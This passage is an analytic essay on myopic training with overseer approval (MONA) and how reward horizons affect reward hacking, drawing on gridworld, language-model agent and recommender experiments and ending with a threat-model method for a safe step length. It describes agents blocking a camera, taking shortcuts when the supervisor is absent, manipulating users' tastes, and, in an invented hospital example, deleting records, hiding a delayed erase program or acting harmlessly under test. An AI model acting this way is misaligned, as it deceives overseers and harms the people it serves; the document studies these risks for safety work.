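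With accurate approval, a horizon of one step is enough to produce the intended behaviour. As the horizon grows, the agent begins to hack from the starting positions where the hack is quickest, and at long horizons it hacks from all of them. The extra reward arrives only when the second box goes in, so the agent starts hacking once the horizon is long enough to include both the move that blocks the camera and the arrival of the second box. If this takes twelve moves from some position, the agent has no reason to block the camera with a horizon of eight, but it does with a horizon of fifteen.

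Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. At short horizons, this produced a third behaviour, in which the agent failed the task. An agent that looks one step ahead relies almost entirely on approval, so if the approval is wrong, it may never get a box into the hole. A longer horizon helps because the agent also takes into account the real reward for the box.

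With noisy approval, then, some horizons are long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to hack. In conversation, Lindner gave Filan a rough figure, saying that "something like five to 15" steps worked fine. This fits the pattern that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which noisier approval calls for a longer horizon and a longer horizon makes hacking more likely. According to Lindner, noise mostly raises the lower end of the range, because the agent has to look further ahead to do better than the poor advice it gets. The number of moves before the hack pays off hardly changes. He had expected noise to do much more damage than it did.

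However, the upper edge of the window may shift somewhat. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but was better at avoiding the hack than an agent with very noisy approval. The errors in the noisy approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box. Errors that large can presumably by chance reward the moves that set up a hack.

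Farquhar and colleagues also made the hack harder by using four partly see-through boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking began. Larger grids lengthened both the hack and the honest solution, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A safe horizon exists in this environment because the agent takes longer to gain from the hack than from the honest solution. The researchers could measure this difference because they had designed the hack, but they point out that developers usually won't know how complex a hack is and will have to estimate it conservatively.

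Other tasks needn't have such an orderly sequence. Consider a choice between two paths, similar to an example that Farquhar and colleagues construct. The first path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the second gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent with a horizon of one step takes the first path. With a horizon of two it takes the second, for a total of 9 rather than −9, and with a horizon of three it takes the first again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with discounting, where the agent chooses one branch at very low and very high discount factors and the other in between. So an agent that behaves well at horizons of 5 and 50 could still misbehave at 20.

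### Neural networks and learned approval

Language models aren't trained by exact calculation, so Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison between MONA and ordinary RL using a small neural network and PPO, a common trial-and-error algorithm. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent learned to push in a single box. In another test, they used MONA to train a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. A short horizon therefore doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

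These agents were trained with perfect approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers trained on recorded runs. For the original methods, he used figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released instead of retraining those agents.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | PPO training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
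| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last column makes the bottom row very hard to interpret. Heath's best agent had about 1/650 of the others' training, and none of his learned-approval runs went beyond 3,072 steps. An agent that rarely pushes in one box has little opportunity to push in two, so the absence of hacking may just reflect incompetence, as Heath acknowledges. With more training, the agent might have learned either the task or the hack. He also tried only horizons of one and four steps, mostly with a single run per setting. The experiment provides useful code for studying learned approval, but we can't yet tell from it whether learned approval is safe or how much performance it sacrifices.

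### Finer feedback without a shorter horizon

If an agent hacks because a reward at the end reinforces every earlier step, a natural remedy is to work out which steps deserve credit. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tried this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of older grid puzzles, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them.

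In a puzzle called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. The agents learned to take the shortcut. At 14 billion parameters, they earned about 40 points on the reward they trained on and about 25 on a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In another puzzle, Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles along the way. The trained agents stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps.

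Çağatan and Zhao first used an algorithm that gives every step of an attempt the same credit. When they switched to one that also compares different actions taken from the same position, the agents in Absent Supervisor still settled on the shortcut. The researchers' explanation is that the models head for the nearest reward from the start and never try the safe route, so the finer credit has no safe behavior to reinforce.

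This didn't test myopia, because it didn't shorten the horizon over which rewards count. A one-step horizon alone probably wouldn't fix Boat Race either, because crossing the arrow earns a reward immediately. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps would have earned about 50 points, compared with about 22 for stepping back and forth, so the agents were doing badly even by the reward as written. An overseer's approval for progress round the track might help more than any change to the horizon.

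Chatbots can also learn the same reward hacks at short and long horizons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user, where the reward is the average score of the replies. Some hacks appeared in both, including packing several questions into one reply. A hack that raises the score of a single reply also raises the average, so lengthening the horizon doesn't remove it.

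*SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between a coding agent's measured and real performance widened as the agent was allowed more steps on a task. But an agent can take more steps without being trained over a longer horizon, so this result doesn't show how a shorter reward horizon would have affected the gap.

### Recommender systems that change their users

Experiments with simulated recommender systems compare short and long horizons in a setting closer to everyday life. A long horizon can reward these systems for changing their users' tastes.

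Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect the system to show them. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so the system can get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender myopically and another over a long horizon. They measured actual engagement, how engaging the same recommendations would have been if users had kept their original tastes, and how engaging they would have been if users had developed their tastes from random recommendations. The combined score in the table adds all three, so a system that greatly changes its users tends to score badly.

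| Training | Engagement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, rewarded on the combined score | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, rewarded on the combined score | 5.28 | 16.05 |

When the reward was engagement alone, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement but a 35% lower combined score. It pushed users' tastes into one narrow region. The myopic system pushed them the same way as a side effect, though much less.

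When the combined score was the reward, the long horizon did better than the short one. That isn't surprising, because an agent with a longer horizon usually gets more of whatever it is rewarded for, and here the reward was also the measure of success. The result suggests that the case for a short horizon depends on how much the reward leaves out. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users are more complicated.

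Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political content and described the same danger, that it may manipulate people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Companies still face commercial pressure to use longer horizons. In *RecoMind* (2025), a recommender trained on rewards over a whole viewing session significantly increased engagement in a live test on a video platform. Engagement would rise if viewers got better recommendations or if they became easier to keep on the platform, so we can't tell from the gains alone which happened.

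A designer can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, added meta-learning, an outer layer of training that adjusts how the system learns, to a toy content recommender. With strong meta-learning, the recommender improved its performance by changing which users it had. Something similar could happen to a team that trains its agents with a one-hour horizon but keeps whichever version had the best month, because that selection favours any behaviour whose benefits arrive within the month.

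### From grid squares to working days

None of these experiments has a step that resembles an hour of research. In the coding task, a step is one answer of at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. In Camera Dropbox, it is a move to the next square. Lindner's range of five to 15 steps therefore can't be converted into minutes or hours, and it wouldn't carry over to a larger grid. Hacking becomes worthwhile once the horizon covers the time from setting up a hack to collecting the reward, and that relation, which explains the range, may generalise better.

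Farquhar and colleagues also kept the size of a step fixed within each task, so the experiments don't show how much more hacking an agent could do within a step lasting hours or days. The errors in approval would probably be different too with steps that long. Lindner called random noise fairly benign, because dangerous hacks are subtle and random errors are unlikely to lead an agent into one. A person who judges a day of unfamiliar work is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, and Lindner considers it an open question whether such mistakes would sometimes reward actions that set up a hack.

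*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that developers have mostly not tested related methods in frontier systems, with myopic training with approval as a notable exception. As a test of that method, it cites the MONA experiments, in which the language-model tasks last two steps. The team started with more complex tasks, but Lindner said in an interview that the language-model agents of the time didn't explore well enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. He expected this to be much easier by the time of the interview, and he most wanted follow-up work to provide realistic demonstrations.

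The longer horizon also had little chance to be useful in the two language-model tasks. The loan applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the MONA agent could include every relevant fact even though it wasn't rewarded for helping the later decision. Lindner would expect MONA to lose some performance if the application were long and the summary had to be short. In the coding task, ordinary RL mainly learned the hack from its extra step, which is why MONA wrote better programs. Ordinary RL could easily do better than MONA on a task where the benefits of good early choices only appear much later.

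## What does an agent lose when its horizon is short?

Some of the best choices look pointless until their results arrive. For example, an odd search in the first hour of the day might improve the report an agent writes that evening. An agent rewarded over the whole day can learn to make that search, but one rewarded over a single hour learns to make it only if it helps within the hour or the overseer can see its value in advance.

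If we measure performance by the total reward for an episode, a perfect optimiser with the full horizon can never do worse than one with a shorter horizon, because it maximises that total. How much performance an agent loses with a shorter horizon depends largely on how many good strategies people can recognise before seeing the results.

### Could experts have taught AlphaGo move 37?

AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and learning from who won. A game of Go typically lasts about 200 moves, so a move could earn credit for a win more than a hundred moves later. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. A player rating the position right after move 37 would have had little reason to prefer that move to a conventional one.

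Filan, who follows computer Go, questioned this example when he interviewed Lindner. By his account, Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he returned he thought hard about it instead of treating it as a mistake. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Lindner expected a human expert to rate the position low because the move was so unlike human play. Filan agreed that a good amateur would, but thought a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner then suggested that a team of experts could debate the move, and accepted that an agent might learn it that way.

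So they agree that people can recognise good moves they would never have played. But training on approval favours the highest-rated option, so an overseer would have to prefer move 37 to the conventional moves, not just recognise that it wasn't a blunder. Filan acknowledged that the commentators remained somewhat sceptical and didn't see why it was the best move. An agent probably wouldn't have learned the move from their first impressions, though it might have from a long debate.

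Filan thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples. They looked bad to people who expected an obvious reply to refute them, and it took perhaps ten more moves to see why the reply failed. An overseer could learn to approve such a move by working through the variations. A horizon of about ten moves, still only a twentieth of the game, might also let the agent discover it with much less help.

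He also proposed training a Go program using approval from a weaker program, about as strong as a good amateur, to see how far the trained program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo make the experiment much easier than it used to be. It would measure how much playing strength is lost with a short horizon, which is easy to do in Go, but it wouldn't measure any gain in safety, because winning is what the designers of a Go program want.

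Lindner is optimistic about work that is easier to judge than to produce. When he advises students, he often reads a research proposal that he thinks is great but wouldn't have come up with himself. He therefore expects that feedback from people like him could train an agent to do research much better than he does, and that feedback from stronger researchers could improve it further. He doesn't claim that such an agent would match the best that outcome-based training could achieve with luck or a well-specified reward.

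### How much approval can make up for

Two theorems make this more precise. Let v_π(s) be the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect from state s onwards. Suppose π describes how an expert would work, and the overseer approves each action according to how well the expert would do from the state it leads to:

$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[v_{\pi}(s_{i+1})\right]$$

Here sᵢ₊₁ is the state after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent trained with this approval does at least as well as the expert from every state:

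$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\geq V_{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the expert would start the iron-supplement review with a general database and expects a final mark of 60. If the agent started with a register of clinical trials instead, the expert would expect a mark of 70. The expert rates the register more highly, so the agent learns to use it. An hour later, the agent again chooses between what the expert would do and anything the expert would rate more highly. Its expected mark can rise above 70 but can't fall below it, because the agent can always do what the expert would do.

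The same calculation can also make the agent miss a good plan. Suppose the register could lead to a mark of 90, but only if followed by an unusual statistical analysis that the expert would never try. Without it, the expert would get 50. The agent then gets less approval for the register than for the database, so it avoids the register. Ordinary RL could discover the register and the analysis as a pair, just as it could discover the lax checklist and the careless review. A one-step horizon removes the incentive to find either pair, whether or not the overseer knows which one is harmful.

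Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert and pure imitation as a zero-step improvement. Developers could go further by measuring how well the improved agent does, using those measurements as the new approval, and repeating the process. This standard method, called policy iteration, reaches the best possible policy when the problem is finite and the calculations are exact. But the approval would then depend on what the agent achieves, so it would reward any hacks the agent had found.

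In the second theorem, mentioned earlier, an optimal policy replaces the expert, and the one-step agent becomes optimal for the whole task. The proof is short because the agent's objective becomes the Bellman equation, the standard condition that an optimal policy satisfies. But the theorem's assumption is very demanding. In Go, the overseer would need to know which side wins from every position under perfect play.

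Both theorems also assume that approval is exact in every state and that training always finds the highest-scoring action. Neither assumption holds for a person judging unfamiliar work. Even when both hold, the expert theorem guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the expert, so the improvement could be zero.

Collecting approval also costs money. MONA saves a little computation because it doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, but Lindner expects that the approval would probably cost more than this saves. In some experiments, though, MONA made it easier for the agent to discover good first steps, so the agent explored from better positions and needed less data.

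Besides shortening the horizon, developers can give up some reward for safety by using a quantiliser, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. It aims for a good result, perhaps at the 90th percentile, instead of the best one, because the highest rewards are the most likely to come from hacks. Filan guessed that a quantiliser would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner thought neither was clearly better, since developers can make either method more or less cautious, and he wanted somebody to compare them in practice.

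### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Performance doesn't always rise steadily with the horizon, as the earlier example of two paths showed. The table gives the totals behind each choice, using the rough step rewards that Lindner gave Filan.

| Optimisation horizon | First path: +1, −10, +100 | Second path: −1, +10, −100 | Choice | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | −1 | First | 91 |
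| Two steps | −9 | 9 | Second | −91 |
| Three steps | 91 | −91 | First | 91 |

The middle columns show the reward the agent counts at each horizon when choosing a path. With a horizon of one step, the agent picks the better path by luck, because the first reward happens to favor the same path as the last. Extending the horizon to two steps gives the agent more information but makes it pick the worse path.

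This agent gets no approval from an overseer, and accurate approval would fix the problem. With a horizon of two, an overseer who correctly forecast the third reward would add 100 to the first path and subtract 100 from the second, so the agent would choose the first. A slightly longer horizon is therefore most likely to backfire when the overseer forecasts poorly and something important happens just after the horizon ends.

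Lindner and his colleagues looked for reasonable assumptions that would rule out such cases but found none they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward tends to resemble the one before it, so that the rewards from two steps predict the distant future better than the reward from one. That seems plausible for some tasks, but many projects bring negative rewards for a long time before any benefit.

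Longer horizons can also hurt when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate from data how their actions change the world, plan as though the estimate were correct, and then act in the real world. It uses two discount factors. The task fixes γ_eval, which is used to evaluate the agent's real performance. The second, γ, determines how far ahead the agent looks when it plans, and the designer can set it lower than γ_eval.

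Their explanation is overfitting, which is when a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. They count the policies that could be optimal for a given reward function if the world could work in any possible way. With γ at 0 there is normally only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ rises, and eventually nearly every policy is counted. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. An agent with a long planning horizon therefore has to choose among many more policies using the same limited data.

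Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much the agent can lose compared with perfect planning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\leq\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the task requires, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data. The best planning horizon is usually intermediate, and it lengthens as data accumulate.

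They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a γ_eval of 0.99. Each agent learned from between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps. The best planning factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a larger problem, where an agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations for each decision. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

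*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern in modern agents that plan with a neural network's predictions of their environment. On all four tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took more than three times as long as at the standard 6, and performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower.

With a perfect model, the second term of the bound is zero, leaving only the loss from short-sightedness. In the worst case, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 could lose 90 units of reward out of a possible 100. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines the perfect-model case and finds that the loss depends on features of the rewards, of how the environment changes, and of how the two interact.

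These results concern how far an agent looks ahead when it plans, so they don't apply directly to an agent that learns from real rewards. Such an agent may still face a similar problem, since it is hard to tell from a single score at the end of a long day which of the day's choices deserved credit. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that reward hacking is different from overfitting and can happen even when an agent generalises perfectly. More data weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument for a short horizon, but it doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

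### What do language-model agents gain from foresight?

Some recent evidence shows that language models can do badly when they choose each step by its immediate appeal. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters answer questions by following a chain of links through a database of facts. They changed only how the agent used the scores assigned to the links. One version took the highest-scoring link each time, another kept several promising chains open at once, and a third tried out some continuations before choosing.

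As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly for the two versions of the agent without lookahead and more slowly for the version with it. Most of the damage happened at the first link. Some links were traps that scored well immediately but led somewhere useless, and both versions without lookahead often chose them. All three versions did equally well when forced to start with the correct link, and all three failed when forced into a trap. With a fuller planning method, the small model often beat the much larger GPT-4o reasoning one step at a time.

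Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that an agent guided only by step-by-step scores can earn no reward in an environment where a better plan would earn an arbitrarily large one. However, their proof doesn't require the scores to contain any information about the future. MONA's approval is supposed to provide that information, so the result mainly shows how much a short-horizon agent depends on its overseer's foresight.

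The lookahead in this study also happens while the agent is working, with no change to the model's training. In principle, developers could train an agent over a short horizon and let it plan ahead when they deploy it. This would recover some of the lost performance, but a planner that searches for the highest reward could find the lax checklist too.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines where agents go wrong as tasks get longer, using more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models across websites, operating systems, databases and robot-style tasks. As the tasks grew, planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting an instruction, came to dominate. Small errors also compound. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a hundred dependent steps only about 37% of the time if it never corrected a mistake.

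Training on the final outcome could plausibly reduce the planning mistakes, because an agent would get credit for early choices that prevent trouble later. An overseer who rewards sensible plans might reduce them too. It is less clear that either would help an agent whose memory can't hold the instructions. The researchers recommend better designs for memory and planning. They tested models from 2025, so the task lengths at which the models failed are probably out of date.

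Neither study measures what long-horizon RL adds, because neither trained the same model over both a short and a long reward horizon. A fair comparison would also need a measure of success separate from the reward. Otherwise a gain could be misleading, as in the simulated recommender system, where a long horizon raised engagement but lowered the combined score.

### Can short-horizon systems compete?

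If a short horizon reduces performance somewhat, developers might still accept it as long as short-horizon systems were good enough. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that they would be. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI systems, and they doubt that the second firm would have a decisive advantage.

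Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect strategy to work the same way, so that superior intelligence helps less with a ten-year plan than with designing a bridge. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors. This is weak evidence, since it shows who gets these jobs, not how much a smarter executive would improve a company's strategy. Unpredictability may also defeat an elaborate plan, but some long-term strategies are simple, such as saving money, which is useful in most of the futures a firm might face.

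Their second reason concerns training. If every step might lead to a dead end, an agent's chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps needed. With a 10% risk at each step, about 35% of attempts get through ten steps but only 0.5% get through fifty. This is a real obstacle, but it has proved less restrictive than it looked in 2022, since developers now train language-model agents over complete episodes.

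Barak and Edelman also argue that people can use an AI adviser's help without trusting it blindly. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could check that reasoning. But an AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after considering an enormous number of possible replies. MONA makes a similar distinction, since its agents learn the plans whose point an overseer can see.

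However, Barak and Edelman use "short-term" more broadly than the MONA paper does. They count winning a game of chess, writing software to a specification and choosing shares to hold for a week as short-term goals, and maximising a company's value over a decade as a long-term one. By this standard, an agent that gets its only reward at the end of an eight-hour day is still a short-term system. Their argument therefore supports avoiding horizons of years much more than it supports choosing an hour over a day.

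One commenter on Barak and Edelman's blog objected that showing most long-term strategies fail isn't enough, because an AI system would need to find only one with a significant advantage. Another objected to classing science as short-term work. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before it was obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. An overseer who judged each year's work by its immediate results might have stopped the project.

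A reply on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing* describes how tampering could also lead to longer horizons. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer on quick feedback, and the programmer learns to tamper with whatever the company measures. The company may then judge the code over a longer period, which would lengthen the AI's horizon even if nobody wanted it to plan for the long term.

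In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which valuable tasks would require training an AI system to pursue long-term goals. Carlsmith focuses mainly on work that would make AI safer, and thinks much of it wouldn't require such training. An AI system could write research papers, run short experiments, look for bugs in code or test a system's security, while people and other AI systems judged the results over fairly short periods. People could consider the long-term consequences themselves.

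Some researchers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that making the world safe from advanced AI may require a long and difficult project that only a powerful long-term optimiser could carry out. Carlsmith replies with an example in which you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI system for a plan, then for the next step as circumstances change, and you reward each proposal immediately according to how good it looks. If you can reliably recognise good and ethical steps, the system's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. You can then reach a distant goal that you couldn't have reached alone, using a system that optimises only for its next reward.

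Rewarding an agent for individual steps works only if people can judge those steps and the agent can't seize control of the reward. Carlsmith acknowledges that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. But if the agent merely learns to make bad plans look good, the result is plans that don't work, which Carlsmith considers different from plans optimised for an AI takeover.

In practice, somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. The billion-dollar example already contains most of the method, since a program could repeatedly request the next step and carry it out without any human judgement in between. Competition also gives companies a reason to train directly over a long horizon if the results are even slightly better, whether or not the short-horizon version would have been good enough. Carlsmith thinks people might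 well train AI systems with long-term goals even if the most important safety work can be done without them.

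## How can a threat model set the longest safe step?

The rule Lindner gave Filan is to choose "the largest time step possible" in which the designer believes the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover.

The recovery test covers actions within a step that cause harm after it ends. Filan described an agent that hands its goal to another optimiser, which could be a computer program, a company or a person following instructions. An agent might need only an hour to launch a program that then runs for months. Even if nothing terrible has happened when the hour ends, the step was too long if people can no longer find and stop the program. Filan worried that an overseer might approve such a program because its stated goal looks fine, without being able to foresee how the program would pursue it.

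Farquhar and colleagues add a margin by saying the step should be "safely smaller" than one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. This might still allow a long step for a weak agent, but they warn that the limit may be tight and hard to estimate for a strongly superhuman one.

Lindner expects designers will need both to test their overseers and to build threat models. A threat model is an explicit account of how an agent could cause a given harm, including the access, abilities and time it would need. People might be able to argue that very short steps are safe, because they have thought through the ways an agent could evade oversight. For somewhat longer steps, experience might be the only evidence of safety, and designers would have to decide how far to rely on it.

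### Opportunity and incentive

Lindner's rule depends on whether the agent could carry out a harmful plan before anybody checks the work, and whether the plan could earn reward within the horizon, so that training reinforces it. A short reward horizon reduces the incentive for such a plan, but it doesn't limit the opportunity unless the work also stops for review.

This gap can appear in MONA's own training, since the agent finishes a whole episode before the algorithm splits it into steps. If the episode lasts a day and each step lasts an hour, the overseer might not look at the second hour's work until the evening. The optimisation horizon is still one step, but the agent has had all day to do damage. The reward horizon also doesn't limit how long users leave the trained agent running.

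Frequent review with a long reward horizon has a different weakness. Suppose somebody stops the agent every hour to inspect its work, but its reward depends on the whole day. The inspection would probably catch an obvious theft, but it might miss a lax checklist that increases the agent's reward that evening. Training would then favour the harmful plans that hourly reviews miss.

A step limits both opportunity and incentive only if the agent stops at the end, somebody judges the work before the agent continues, and nothing that happens later changes the reward for that step.

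Some harmful plans also raise reward immediately. For example, an agent's hourly reward might include the money it saves on data storage. Deleting the backups would raise this reward within minutes, so cutting the horizon from a day to an hour wouldn't remove the incentive. By contrast, a plan to hold the backups to ransom next month would earn no reward within the hour.

A threat model should still include the ransom plan, because an agent with no incentive to carry it out could do so anyway, or do the same damage by accident.

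### From a list of harms to a number of minutes

Lindner and his colleagues don't spell out how to turn a threat model into a step length. A designer could do it in six stages:

1. **List the harms.** These are the outcomes that would be catastrophic or impossible to undo. Michael K. Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, suggested a related list to Kraus, who interviewed him for the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024. Cohen's list would contain the dangerous capabilities that indicate an agent could escape human control.
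2. **Trace the routes to each harm.** This requires knowing everything the agent is able to do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes that developers give regulators a description of every action an agent may take on its own. If the possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe, Osogami considers the agent unfit for deployment.
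3. **Estimate the shortest time to an irreversible state.** This state may come well before the visible damage. Farquhar and colleagues mention agents that prevent their own correction, either by spreading too widely for anyone to fix them or by actively resisting. Once that happens, people have lost control even if nothing has broken yet.
4. **Subtract the time for review and response.** Somebody has to read the work, recognise the problem, cut off the agent's access and stop anything it has left running.
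5. **Add a margin.** The estimates will be wrong, and an error in one direction is much worse than an error in the other.
6. **Repeat when the model or its access changes.** A new tool or password can open a faster route. So can a new ability, and Farquhar and colleagues single out self-replication. If models look capable of it, they say, developers should presume that some important reward hacks will escape detection or be impossible to fix.

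Stages three to five amount to a short calculation:

$$\text{longest step}=\frac{\text{fastest route}-\text{review and response}}{\text{margin}}$$

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to maintain its computers. The worst harm the agent's designers list is the permanent loss of all patient records, and they find three ways the agent could cause this loss. The figures in this example are invented.

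- The agent finds an administrator's password in old files (40 minutes), gets into the backup system (25 minutes) and overwrites the records and their backups (68 minutes). This takes 133 minutes.
- The agent writes a program that will erase everything next month, and hides it so well that the staff couldn't find it in time. This takes 210 minutes.
- The agent persuades members of staff to do the damage for it. This takes 400 minutes.

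The fastest route takes 133 minutes. Subtracting 30 minutes for review and response leaves 103, and halving that for a twofold margin gives 51.5, or about 50 minutes. The hidden program counts as 210 minutes because the staff could no longer save the records after that point, even though the records would survive for another month.

The table shows how the limit changes when the designers alter the agent or its access. Each row starts from the original agent unless otherwise noted.

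| Change | Fastest route | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| No access to the backup system | 210 minutes | 90 minutes |
| No access to backups, and no way to leave programs running | 400 minutes | 185 minutes |
| Two copies working together | 79 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| One copy, twice as fast | 66.5 minutes | About 18 minutes |
| One copy, four times as fast | 33 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

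If removing a permission blocks the agent's fastest route to harm, the next fastest route sets the limit. Without access to the backups, the agent could work for 90 minutes at a time instead of 50. If it rarely needs them, the designers get a longer step with little loss of performance. But removing a permission that the fastest route doesn't need wouldn't lengthen the step.

Two copies can split the password search and the overwriting, but in this example they can't split the 25 minutes it takes to get into the backup system. Together they need 20 + 25 + 34 = 79 minutes. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 25 minutes. Review and response take 30 minutes, so with enough copies, no step would be short enough.

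An agent that works twice as fast needs a limit almost two-thirds shorter, because the staff still need 30 minutes to respond. A team that upgraded to a faster model but kept the old 50-minute limit could lose the records before anyone had time to act.

The twofold margin also protects less than it seems to. With a 50-minute step and 30 minutes for review and response, people regain control 80 minutes after the step begins. That is soon enough if the fastest route takes 90 minutes, but too late if it takes half the estimated 133. To allow for an error that large, the designers should halve the 133 minutes before subtracting 30, which gives a limit of about 36 minutes.

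A bigger problem is a route that nobody thought of, such as an old maintenance tool that could wipe the archive in ten minutes. The designers could ask security experts, or the agent itself, to attempt the harm in an isolated copy of the hospital's systems. If the agent succeeds in an hour, their estimate of 133 minutes was too high. They learn less if it fails, because a capable agent may recognise a test environment and behave harmlessly there, as Osogami warns.

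Under a 50-minute limit, the agent could also spread a 133-minute route over three steps. Reviewers would then have two chances to notice the attack before the records are gone, but they would have to recognise it while it was unfinished. So the limit still depends on how well people or other AI systems can judge the work.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of an AI system's decisions matters very little. Slow correction is good enough in such a situation, because people only care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, it does some damage, but retraining it on what happened changes its behaviour before anything irreversible occurs.

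Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the delay before training catches up with the latest data, counted in decisions. Their product, ρk, is roughly the damage the system can do before its developers correct it. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than an amount proportional to

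$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it is a tenth as large after 10,000 decisions as after 100. Occasional mistakes therefore matter less over time, but this is reassuring only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy all of a hospital group's records, ρ is enormous, and good average behaviour provides little reassurance.

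We can think of Lindner's rule as a way to keep this product small. Removing permissions lowers ρ, and checking the work sooner can lower k. However, Christiano's delay includes retraining, while the 30 minutes in the hospital example cover only stopping the agent and dealing with what it has done. If the designers restart the agent an hour later without retraining it, it may try again.

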